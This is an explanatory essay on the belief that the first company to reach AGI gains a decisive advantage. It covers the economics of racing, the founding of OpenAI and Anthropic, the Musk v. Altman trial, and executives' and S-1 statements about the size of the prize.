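# The belief that the first firm to reach AGI wins a decisive prize, and how it drives racing

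## What it means to expect a decisive prize from AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build it, and many of the people who run or fund them believe the first to succeed will win a decisive prize, meaning an overwhelming and lasting advantage over everyone else. Even if this belief is false, it gives a firm that holds it reason to spend more, move faster and accept more risk than it would if it expected second place to be nearly as valuable.

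### The terms and the firms

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require more than this. Their AGI is at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, from mathematics to literature. A system could meet OpenAI's definition and still fail at many jobs, so two firms could disagree about whether anyone had reached AGI. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, but people use the word loosely. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Masayoshi Son, who heads the Japanese investment group SoftBank and has put large sums into OpenAI, has described it as exceeding human capabilities by a factor of 10,000.

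Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which can then improve AI further. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 called the runaway growth that might follow an "intelligence explosion", as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest rivals, judged that it had not reached that point but had gone part of the way. By May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged, while people still chose most of the problems to work on.

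Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, could shrink the prize. Weights are the numbers that define a model's behavior and capture what it has learned (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish open-weight release from full open source, since most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training pipeline to themselves. They also point out that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. A good free substitute therefore stays available to a rival's customers for as long as they want it.

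Commoditization happens when rival models become interchangeable, so that price falls toward cost and profit moves elsewhere. Dubach (2025), in *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, expects this even if AGI arrives by 2028. On this view, several providers would probably reach AGI at about the same time and fight a price war, and the profit would go to whoever owned the applications and customer relationships.

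OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, are the best-known frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. They compete with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which merged with SpaceX in February 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Microsoft backed OpenAI early and also develops its own models. Mistral, in France, and DeepSeek, in China, became known for their open-weight models. In January 2025, DeepSeek startled Washington with a model that, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, performed comparably to some of OpenAI's best at a far lower price. Recent leads among these firms have been short. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes the advantage passing from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic between the fall of 2025 and the following spring.

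### Three versions of the belief

People who talk about winning the race to AGI can mean quite different things by it.

The commercial version holds that the first firm to reach AGI captures most of the profit. Son told SoftBank's shareholders in June 2025 that he wanted the company to become the biggest platform provider for superintelligence within ten years. He likened that position to those of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which benefit from a "winner takes all" dynamic. TIME notes that AGI could begin to automate much of a world economy worth more than $100 trillion a year. But the first firm would keep a large share of that value only if it could charge more than cost. If several firms sell near-identical systems, AGI could transform the economy while most of the gains go to the people who buy it.

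In the self-improvement version, the leader's advantage grows over time because, if AI does the research, the firm with the best AI also does research fastest. In most industries, a follower can catch up by copying the leader. According to TIME, the reasoning in the industry is that a firm could build an AI as good as a human software engineer, make a million copies, and wake up to a decade's worth of progress. Anthropic made a related forecast in a 2023 pitch deck for investors, which AIwire (2023) quoted from TechCrunch's reporting. It predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it expects AI doing AI research to become the determining factor in the pace of progress within a few years.

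An intelligence explosion is sufficient for dominance but not necessary, because a lead can also compound in other ways. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organization RAND, separates a first-mover advantage, which is a time-limited lead, from a decisive economic advantage, in which feedback keeps widening the gap until the follower can no longer close it. Two of the feedback loops in Sytsma's model need no self-improving AI. Wide use of a system generates experience that improves it, and the earnings from that use pay for chips and data centers that a poorer rival cannot match. In many of the simulated cases, however, the follower caught up. The model's competitors are also two economic blocs, so applying it to companies requires assuming that the winning firm, rather than its customers, suppliers or government, collects enough of the gains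 to keep reinvesting.

In the most extreme version of the belief, which concerns power, the first firm, or whoever controls it, could dominate everyone else. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard term, "decisive strategic advantage", for a lead large enough to permit "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who doubt the conclusion, lay out the usual argument for it. AGI would automate most or all labor. Large groups of AGI systems would then speed up economic and technological progress, and overwhelming economic and technological superiority would turn into military superiority. According to TIME, the possibilities officials have in mind include knocking an adversary's nuclear arsenal offline.

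OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wrote in *Our principles* that a handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence might hold power in the future, and that a decentralized outcome would be much better. Earlier the same month, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, he blamed "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'" for making people do crazy things.

These versions are worth keeping apart because evidence against one may not count against another. Falling prices for AI services are evidence against the commercial version, but they are fairly weak evidence about what would happen after a lab had automated its own research. A firm could also earn most of an industry's profit for decades without dominating anyone, because courts and legislatures could still tax it, regulate it or break it up. Under the power version, a technological lead of a few months might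 be enough if the leader used it to stop its rivals from catching up. The firm itself doesn't have to benefit, since a government that took over the winning project would hold the power, and the shareholders might get very little.

### Second place, and who comes first instead

How much a firm gains by winning depends on what it would get by losing. In a winner-take-all contest the first finisher collects almost the whole reward, while in a winner-take-most contest the others keep a worthwhile share. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the AGI race as close to winner-take-all, with a substantial prize for the winner and little upside for anyone who follows. Son's own comparison fits that picture less well than it first appears, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google each dominate some market but also compete with one another in cloud computing, and all three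 make money from it.

Losing can also be worse than getting nothing. Some developers hurry because they hope to win the prize, others because they fear what a rival would do with it, and many for both reasons. TIME observed both motives in a simulation exercise in Paris, where former officials, academics and AI researchers played the United States and China. Both teams expected AGI to bring them "unimaginable power and riches", and neither dared contemplate what the other might do with the same power.

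Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a payoff table that can be read in the same way. It shows the choice as someone who favors racing sees it. If neither side races, each gets 3. If only one side races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Hope is the motive for racing against an idle rival, since doing so raises the payoff from 3 to 4. Fear is the motive when the rival is already racing, since joining in raises the payoff from 0 to 2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of the numbers matters, so the table cannot show which motive is stronger, but either one is enough to make racing look like the better choice.

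A lab that planned to give away all its profits would still have reason to hurry if it expected a careless or tyrannical rival to win otherwise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that worries about a rival turning its lead into a decisive advantage could push otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that an effective slowdown would probably be good, and in the same essay that whoever continued while others paused "could inherit the lead".

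How much a firm fears losing the race depends on who would win it. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first. The promise makes sense only if some rivals' victories would be nearly as good as OpenAI's own. Fear of a rival and desire for the prize also call for different remedies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that sharing the prize reduces the incentive to be first. That should work on a firm that wants the money, but it would do less to calm a firm that dreads how a rival would use its power. Both motives weaken if the prize is not decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror" in that case, because the losers can band together and may catch up.

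### The arithmetic of a very large prize

Suppose that a firm can raise its chance of winning by two percentage points if it spends an extra $100 billion. On average the spending brings in 2 percent of the prize, so it pays only if

0.02 × prize > $100 billion, that is, if the prize exceeds $5 trillion.

With a prize of $200 billion, the same two points are worth $4 billion, and the firm loses $96 billion on the bet. AI firms now raise sums on this scale. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

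A profit of $250 billion a year is worth $5 trillion today if it continues forever and investors discount the future at 5 percent a year. That annual profit is about a quarter of one percent of world output, so a $5 trillion prize is less outlandish than it sounds. The assumption that the profit continues forever is harder to defend. If the firm kept its position for only five years, the same annual profit would be worth at most $1.25 trillion, and two percentage points of probability would be worth no more than $25 billion. Much of the case for the $100 billion therefore depends on how long the lead lasts.

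The valuations also don't show what investors think the prize is. A price of $965 billion is equally consistent with a one-in-five chance of winning about $4.8 trillion and with near certainty of owning a very successful software company.

"Prize" in this calculation means the difference between winning and losing, so it depends on what second place is worth and how much a firm fears its rival's victory. Suppose two firms are competing for a market worth $10 trillion, and one can spend an extra $100 billion to raise its chance of winning by two percentage points. If the winner gets everything, those two points are worth $200 billion and the spending pays off. If the market splits 70 to 30, the difference is only $4 trillion, the two points are worth $80 billion, and the spending doesn't pay off. Now suppose a firm expects to gain $3 trillion by winning. That gain alone makes two points worth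 $60 billion, which is too little to justify the spending. If the firm also regards its rival's victory as a harm equivalent to losing $3 trillion, the difference becomes $6 trillion, and the two points are worth $120 billion, which does justify it.

The same calculation applies to safety testing. Suppose a round of tests delays a model and lowers its developer's chance of winning the prize by two percentage points. If the prize is $200 billion, skipping the tests is worth $4 billion, and a single serious accident could easily cost more than that. If the prize is $5 trillion, skipping them is worth $100 billion. Formal race models analyze this trade-off between speed and care in detail.

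These figures are only illustrative, and nobody knows how much spending $100 billion would raise a firm's chance of winning. Data centers also serve paying customers, so a firm that loses the race recovers some of its money. If every competitor spends the same extra amount, their odds may stay the same, with each firm afraid to be the one that stops. And a person who thinks the winner will decide humanity's future is not really comparing dollars, so almost any sacrifice can seem worthwhile to them.

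### From belief to behavior

Racing, strictly speaking, means developing faster, or with less care, than a firm would choose if no rival could get there first. The expectation of a decisive prize causes racing only if a firm's belief about the prize creates an incentive to race and the firm acts on it. The incentive comes from what the firm believes about the prize, whatever its true size. In a RAND model of international competition, actors therefore weigh the *perceived* benefits of moving first against the perceived risks.

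Talk of a decisive prize does not always lead to racing. Executives may promote the idea to raise money without believing it. They may believe it and still have little incentive to act, because a contract limits what the winner can keep or because extra spending would barely change the odds of winning. Even when the incentive is strong, a shortage of chips, a law, or employees who refuse to take part can hold a firm back. Without such obstacles, the effect may be severe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms in a large enough market race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value.

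Firms can also rush because they are competing for customers, as in any industry, or because they fear going out of business. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which firms take too little care when weak profits are the main threat to their survival. A company in that position might release an AI model early to stay solvent, even if it expected no decisive prize. A large budget or a hurried launch is therefore weak evidence of the belief by itself. Stronger evidence would be conduct that makes sense only if coming second were nearly worthless, such as spending far more than a profitable second place could repay.

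## Fear of a rival in the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began as an attempt to keep another company from reaching AGI first. Its founders feared Google, which had bought the London AI lab DeepMind in 2014, and within two years some of them feared one another too. A lawsuit later made many of their emails public. The emails are better evidence of motive than most public statements, because the founders were writing to colleagues years before they faced each other in court. But the two sides chose much of what was released, so the record is incomplete.

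### An alternative to Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup funder Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with the technology belonging to the world through a nonprofit and the staff earning startup-like pay if it worked. Musk answered two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, which reproduces the exchange from court documents.

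A month later, in June 2015, Altman set out a plan in an email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He gave the mission as "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology when the right course was not obvious. Altman also suggested delaying a letter calling for AI regulation until the lab had started. Musk agreed to all of it. The founders wanted to spread the benefits of AGI widely, and planned to do so by building it first.

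Musk's fear of Google was partly personal. He testified in 2026 that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He also said he had wanted a "counterpoint" to a company with all the money, computers and talent (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). The name he suggested for the new lab, "Freemind", was a dig at DeepMind (Big Technology, *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*).

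Greg Brockman, another co-founder, explained the theory behind the project in March 2016, in answers he drafted for *Wired*. If many agents had about the same capabilities, he wrote, they could "keep any one bad actor in check". On this view, a new competitor makes the world safer by making it less likely that any single company will dominate. The theory largely omits how competition affects the speed of development, an effect the founders felt almost at once.

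Fear of a rival first affected OpenAI's budget. In November 2015, Musk rejected a plan to announce $100 million in funding and asked for $1 billion, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". On launch day in December, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI to kill it. Altman proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. According to *OpenAI Email Archives*, the lab raised every founding salary from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after it launched, and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

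In February 2016 Brockman asked Musk how much to offer two more recruits, one of whom was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 a year in stock at Google. Musk told him to go higher, since without the best people in the world they would "get whipped by Deepmind". He wrote that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A few days earlier he had guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, and he wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, recruited from Google, was calmer and replied that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing.

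Sutskever was right about the timing, since no one had AGI by early 2019. Musk defended his guess by arguing that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That may be a sensible rule for a single firm, but if every lab follows it, each will race against rivals that are less advanced than it thinks.

### The same fear, turned on Musk

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's researchers had concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. Sutskever reported in June that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times larger, because engineers had learned to link hundreds of chips for a single experiment. In July he proposed expanding from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 and estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. Although OpenAI's founders had created the lab to prevent a monopoly, one item on his list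 was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras.

OpenAI (2024) wrote, while Musk was suing it, that its founders, including Musk, had agreed that summer to create a for-profit company. They then had to settle who would control it. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, wrote in messages that Musk wanted a stake of 50 to 60 percent. He also wanted to be chief executive and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but added that this would change quickly. He expected a board of perhaps 16 people, on which he would have about a quarter of the influence.

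Brockman and Sutskever did not trust Musk to give up control of the company. On September 20, 2017, they sent him and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". Musk feared Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and they used that fear to argue against him: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They said it would therefore be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose. Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they answered that the negotiation had shown how much absolute control mattered to him, and that he might well keep it once AGI was near.

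Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* highlights the questions Brockman and Sutskever put to Altman, the email's other recipient, including whether AGI was really his main motivation. They also admitted that they had not pressed the question of control earlier because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. Fear of a dictatorship and hope of getting rich were both present in the same negotiation.

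Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. The lab remained a nonprofit for the time being. In January 2018 he wrote that it was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", and that without dramatic action "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance". He proposed greatly expanding OpenAI, the AI work at his car company Tesla, or both.

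Brockman agreed that OpenAI had to grow, but he wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and added that they were not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". OpenAI's charter, which followed in April 2018, expresses a similar idea by promising to assist a careful rival that gets close to AGI first.

Musk left OpenAI in February 2018. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes documents in which Zilis urged him that month to find some way to slow Hassabis down, calling it the only "non-negotiable net good action" she could see. Musk doubted that he could do so in a meaningful way. In December he put the probability that OpenAI would be relevant to DeepMind and Google, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, at zero, "Not 1%." He said it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. OpenAI created a for-profit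 arm with capped returns in March 2019, took billions from Microsoft, and released ChatGPT in 2022. Its success does not quite refute Musk, because his forecast was conditional on the lab's resources, but it does show that a challenger with enough money could contest a lead that had looked permanent to a well-informed insider in 2018.

### What the trial added

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The case went to trial before a federal jury in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. After three weeks of trial, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had filed too late. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims on May 18, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Because the finding was about timing, it did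 not settle which side had told the truth about the founding. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

The testimony about control mostly confirmed the emails. In *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported Altman's recollection that the other founders once asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, and that Musk said perhaps it "should pass to my children". Altman told the jury that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was a belief that no one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. Sutskever said that Musk's push for a controlling stake had felt aggressive to him. Altman had an obvious interest in presenting the dispute this way, but the same complaint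 appears in the "Honest Thoughts" email, written when its senders still hoped to keep Musk as a partner.

Brockman's private journal was more awkward for OpenAI. "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," he wrote in 2017, in an entry quoted by TechCentral's *Greg Brockman’s diary takes centre stage in Musk vs OpenAI* (2026). In another he asked himself: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The journal makes it harder to say how much of the decision to build a for-profit competitor came from fear. It does not show that Brockman's worry about a dictatorship was fake, since he could have wanted a billion dollars and also dreaded what Musk would do with AGI.

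The case that fear of a rival motivated OpenAI's founders is stronger for 2015, because people who mainly wanted to get rich from AI had easier ways to do it. At the time, OpenAI offered no equity of its own and paid less than its recruits could get elsewhere. Facebook had verbally offered one of the founding researchers about $1.25 million a year.

The jury at the trial also heard testimony about the belief in a decisive prize. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, testified that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big advantage and a growing lead. He also said that the "winner take all" struggle was a threat to humanity. OpenAI's lawyers defended the restructuring as necessary to compete with DeepMind in an expensive race. Competition with DeepMind, which Altman had wanted to forestall when he wrote his first email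 eleven years earlier, was still the company's reason for raising more money.

### Anthropic

Seven of OpenAI's leaders left and founded Anthropic in 2021, among them Dario Amodei, who had been vice president of research, and his sister Daniela Amodei. At the time, the company attributed the split to "directional differences". In a 2023 interview with Fortune, Dario Amodei described a group inside OpenAI who, after working on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, believed that models would keep improving as developers added computing power, but that someone also had to make them safe. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, he denied that the group had left because of the Microsoft deal or because they objected to selling AI in itself. He said the disagreement was about how to do these things carefully and honestly, and that it was more productive to carry out one's own vision than to keep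 arguing with someone else's.

That disagreement explains why the founders left OpenAI, but not why they built a competitor instead of studying safety at a university or setting up a nonprofit to test other companies' models. In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic argued that some dangers might appear only in the most capable systems, so safety researchers need access to them. It argued that this requires an institution that can build such systems and still put safety first. The founders also hoped to influence other AI companies. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and its rivals feel pressure to copy it.

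The Anthropic founders describe a worry about carelessness more than tyranny, and none of these accounts portrays OpenAI as a future dictatorship the way Musk's emails portray DeepMind. The founders also say that a careful firm has to be near the front to have any influence. That reasoning doesn't require a decisive prize, since a company could hope to set an example for its industry even if five firms shared the profits equally.

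In its 2023 pitch deck, Anthropic forecast that the leaders of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". According to AIwire's April 2023 summary of a TechCrunch report on the deck, Anthropic had raised $704 million in its first two rounds and wanted $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend $1 billion over the next 18 months on "Claude-next", a model ten times more powerful than any then available, and told investors that such models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy".

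In a fundraising document, a forecast like this gives investors a deadline. If the lead becomes permanent in 2025 or 2026, and a model takes about 18 months to build, an investor who waits until 2025 has missed the chance. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the company's safety statement of the previous month, in which it expressed concern about speeding up AI progress. The two are compatible if "anyone" meant new entrants, since Anthropic could have aimed to keep pace with OpenAI while both moved further ahead of everyone else. But an investor would more naturally take the forecast to mean that the leaders would stay ahead of all competitors, and that Anthropic intended to be one of those leaders.

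Google was among Anthropic's backers. The Financial Times had reported that it invested $300 million to $400 million for a stake of about 10 percent. OpenAI's founders had set out to prevent Google's dominance, and Google was now helping to fund a competitor to OpenAI.

### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk started xAI in 2023. In March of that year he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training their most powerful systems. In a television interview the next month, he presented his plan as a third option beside Google and the partnership of OpenAI and Microsoft, much the same case Altman had made to him in 2015. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he told the jury at the trial that nobody seeking a profit should control AI, because it might otherwise end up "killing us all", and then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit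 company. Judge Gonzalez Rogers remarked to the lawyers that, despite the risks he described, Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space".

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence the following month, with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company's only product would be a safe superintelligence, and its structure was meant to protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. It planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. The announcement named no rival, so it is a weaker example of a company founded out of fear of one. Still, Sutskever had warned of an AGI dictatorship in 2017, and he had now co-founded another company trying to build superintelligence.

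### How fear of one winner produces more competitors

Suppose a founder distrusts Google and thinks it has an 80 percent chance of reaching AGI first. A new lab would cut that to 50 percent and have a 30 percent chance itself. If the founder trusts the new lab, the chance of a bad winner falls by 30 percentage points, which could justify almost any effort. For someone who distrusts both labs, the chance of a bad winner is still 80 percent. That person can reason the same way and start a third lab.

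The sequence from DeepMind to OpenAI to Anthropic and xAI fits this reasoning fairly well, because people who had funded or led OpenAI founded all three of the later companies. The numbers don't include each new lab's effects on the others. It bids for the same researchers and chips, and it adds a rival that might reach AGI first. It also needs enough money to compete seriously, which pushes it toward investors and products even if its founders planned for neither.

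Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger during Altman's brief removal as chief executive in November 2023. The merger would have reduced the number of competitors by one, but it did not happen. A merger also requires each side to accept the other's control, and mistrust over control had led to the founding of several of these companies.

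Brockman's 2016 argument still has some force against the charge that all this only made matters worse. Several labs of similar strength are less likely to leave the world with a single ruler than one lab far in front, and the short leads of 2025 and 2026 are close to what OpenAI's founders said they wanted. But a lab with close rivals has less time for caution. Whether the trade was good depends on whether a monopoly or an accident is the greater danger, and the founders disagreed about that.

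OpenAI and Anthropic answer critics by saying that staying out would have left the field to less careful firms. In his first email, Altman assumed that someone would build AI whatever he did. Anthropic repeated the point in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The argument is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. By 2021 at least two well-funded labs were pursuing AGI, and they would have continued if Anthropic's seven founders had stayed out. When OpenAI was founded in 2015, there was one clear leader and, as it turned out, more time than Musk believed.

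Nearly every founder has made the same argument about somebody else. Altman made it about Google, Musk about Google and then OpenAI, and Anthropic about developers in general who care less about safety. They can't all have been the careful alternative. Once several labs act on the premise that AGI is coming anyway, their own work becomes a large part of the reason it is coming.

Anthropic says it held back in 2022 when it could have moved ahead, which is one fair test of a lab that claims to be more careful. It had trained a first version of Claude by that spring and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

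## What the heads of AI companies have said about winning

Few heads of AI companies have said in public that the first firm to reach AGI will take nearly everything. They more often describe how large the prize is, or how dangerous it would be for one country or company to hold it. Several have told interviewers that they expect the industry to end up with a handful of competing suppliers. Most of these public statements are milder than Musk's private emails about DeepMind or the forecast in Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck that nobody would catch the leaders.

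### Who would collect the profit

Altman made the most extreme public statement of the commercial version, and one of the earliest, in May 2019, two months after OpenAI created its for-profit arm. He told a TechCrunch journalist on stage that OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe" if it succeeded. A light cone is the region of space and time that light from a given point can reach, so Altman was talking about everything anyone on Earth could ever affect. He was explaining why OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and added that no single group of investors should own that much.

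Altman later said on Lex Fridman's podcast, in March 2023, that the world would have many AGIs and that OpenAI did not need to outcompete everyone. Two years after that, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the analyst Ben Thompson asked him which would be worth more in five years, a site with a billion daily users or the best model. Altman chose the site. On that view, a firm that reached AGI first but lacked the users would have the less valuable asset. One company could still gain a lasting advantage from its users' habits, as Google did in search.

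He has also talked about how much of the value other people would keep. In Rescale's *Fireside Chat with Sam Altman*, he recalled a veteran of Xerox's PARC who thought the lab had created $30 trillion of value. Altman hoped that OpenAI's work would enable $300 trillion "for other companies", and that OpenAI would capture some of it too. PARC's history doesn't fit the expectation that the inventor takes the prize, because its researchers developed much of the modern personal computer and other companies made most of the money. But even a small share would justify a great deal of effort, since 1 percent of $300 trillion is $3 trillion.

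Amodei has given a more definite forecast. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, he compared AI models to cloud computing, where entry is so expensive that only three or four large suppliers compete. He thought models differed from one another more than clouds do, which would help their makers charge more than cost. This is at most a winner-take-most forecast, and it implies a much smaller gap between winning and losing than the pitch deck Anthropic had shown investors three years before.

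Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, rejects the idea of a single winner. In February 2025 he told Patel that corporate customers would not tolerate one, because large buyers insist on more than one supplier, and that open-source models would act as a check on closed ones. He conceded that some consumer markets might go to one company. He also dismissed labs' own declarations that they had reached AGI, and proposed economic growth of 10 percent a year as a better test. Microsoft rents computers to many AI developers and owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it can do well whichever model leads. But his argument about corporate buyers doesn't depend on that interest, and it resembles what happened in cloud computing.

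Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral in Paris, objects to the goal of AGI itself. He told The New York Times in April 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. His company sells models that customers can run and adapt themselves, a business that would make little sense if one system were about to do everything. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha, once Germany's best-known AI lab, was gloomier. He told Bloomberg that September that having a European language model was no longer enough to support a business. Both men doubt that the best general model is the most valuable thing to own. They also run, or ran, companies that could not match American spending, so it is natural for them to doubt that spending more is how to win.

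Mark Zuckerberg's view is less clear. In July 2025 he grouped Meta's AI projects under a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and predicted "a new era for humanity". The Spectator's *The race to superintelligence* quotes him as "fully committed to doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way". He clearly wants to be in front, but the statement leaves open what he thinks the followers would get. In a public letter later that month, he said he wanted to give everyone a superintelligence of their own, and contrasted this with companies that would direct it centrally to automate all valuable work. The stronger claim, that whoever owns the winning model will "dominate the world", comes from the Spectator's columnist, though readers of the article could easily attribute it to Zuckerberg.

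### The size of the prize in the share-offering documents

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all filed to sell shares to the public. In the United States, companies do this with a registration statement called an S-1. Investors can sue over misleading claims in an S-1, so executives and their lawyers choose their words more carefully than they would in a podcast.

SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI, gave the largest estimate. Fortune (2026) reported that the company put its "total addressable market" at $28.5 trillion and called it "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history". Space accounted for $370 billion of the total, and internet and mobile service for $1.6 trillion. AI accounted for the other $26.5 trillion, or 93 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Of the AI figure, $22.7 trillion was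 software and services for businesses.

Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) essentially defines a total addressable market as the most revenue a company could take in if every possible customer bought from it. All the suppliers in a market share that potential revenue. A company could believe in SpaceX's $26.5 trillion figure and still expect ten firms to split the market, so the figure supports the idea of an enormous prize but not a decisive one. It is also about 800 times Anthropic's annualized revenue, based on the $16.29 billion Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026.

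In *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (2026), Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who now studies the economics of AI at Stanford, offers an explanation of where the number comes from. He points out that companies and consumers worldwide spend only $5 trillion to $6 trillion on information technology and software. He infers that the rest of the business market must be wages, and that SpaceX expects to replace white-collar workers with AI and collect what their employers used to pay them. He puts those wages at about $30 trillion a year worldwide. The inference is plausible, since it is hard to find $17 trillion of new business revenue anywhere else, but it is Graylin's, not SpaceX's, and he is arguing against the belief in a decisive prize. Even if he is right about the wages, an employer that replaces a $60,000 salary with AI will pay $60,000 for the AI only if no other AI company offers it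 for less.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also attributes some of its market data to management's own calculations and cautions investors "not to give undue weight to such information". Such warnings are standard in these filings, but they do make the $28.5 trillion figure a poor guide to what SpaceX would be willing to bet. The company planned to raise about $75 billion by selling 555,555,555 shares at $135 each.

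Anthropic made its S-1 public on October 26, 2026. The company called AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history" and wrote of an "age of miracles" (quoted in Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*). It also told investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Both passages concern AI's effects on the world, but a buyer of the shares needs to know how much of the benefit Anthropic can charge for.

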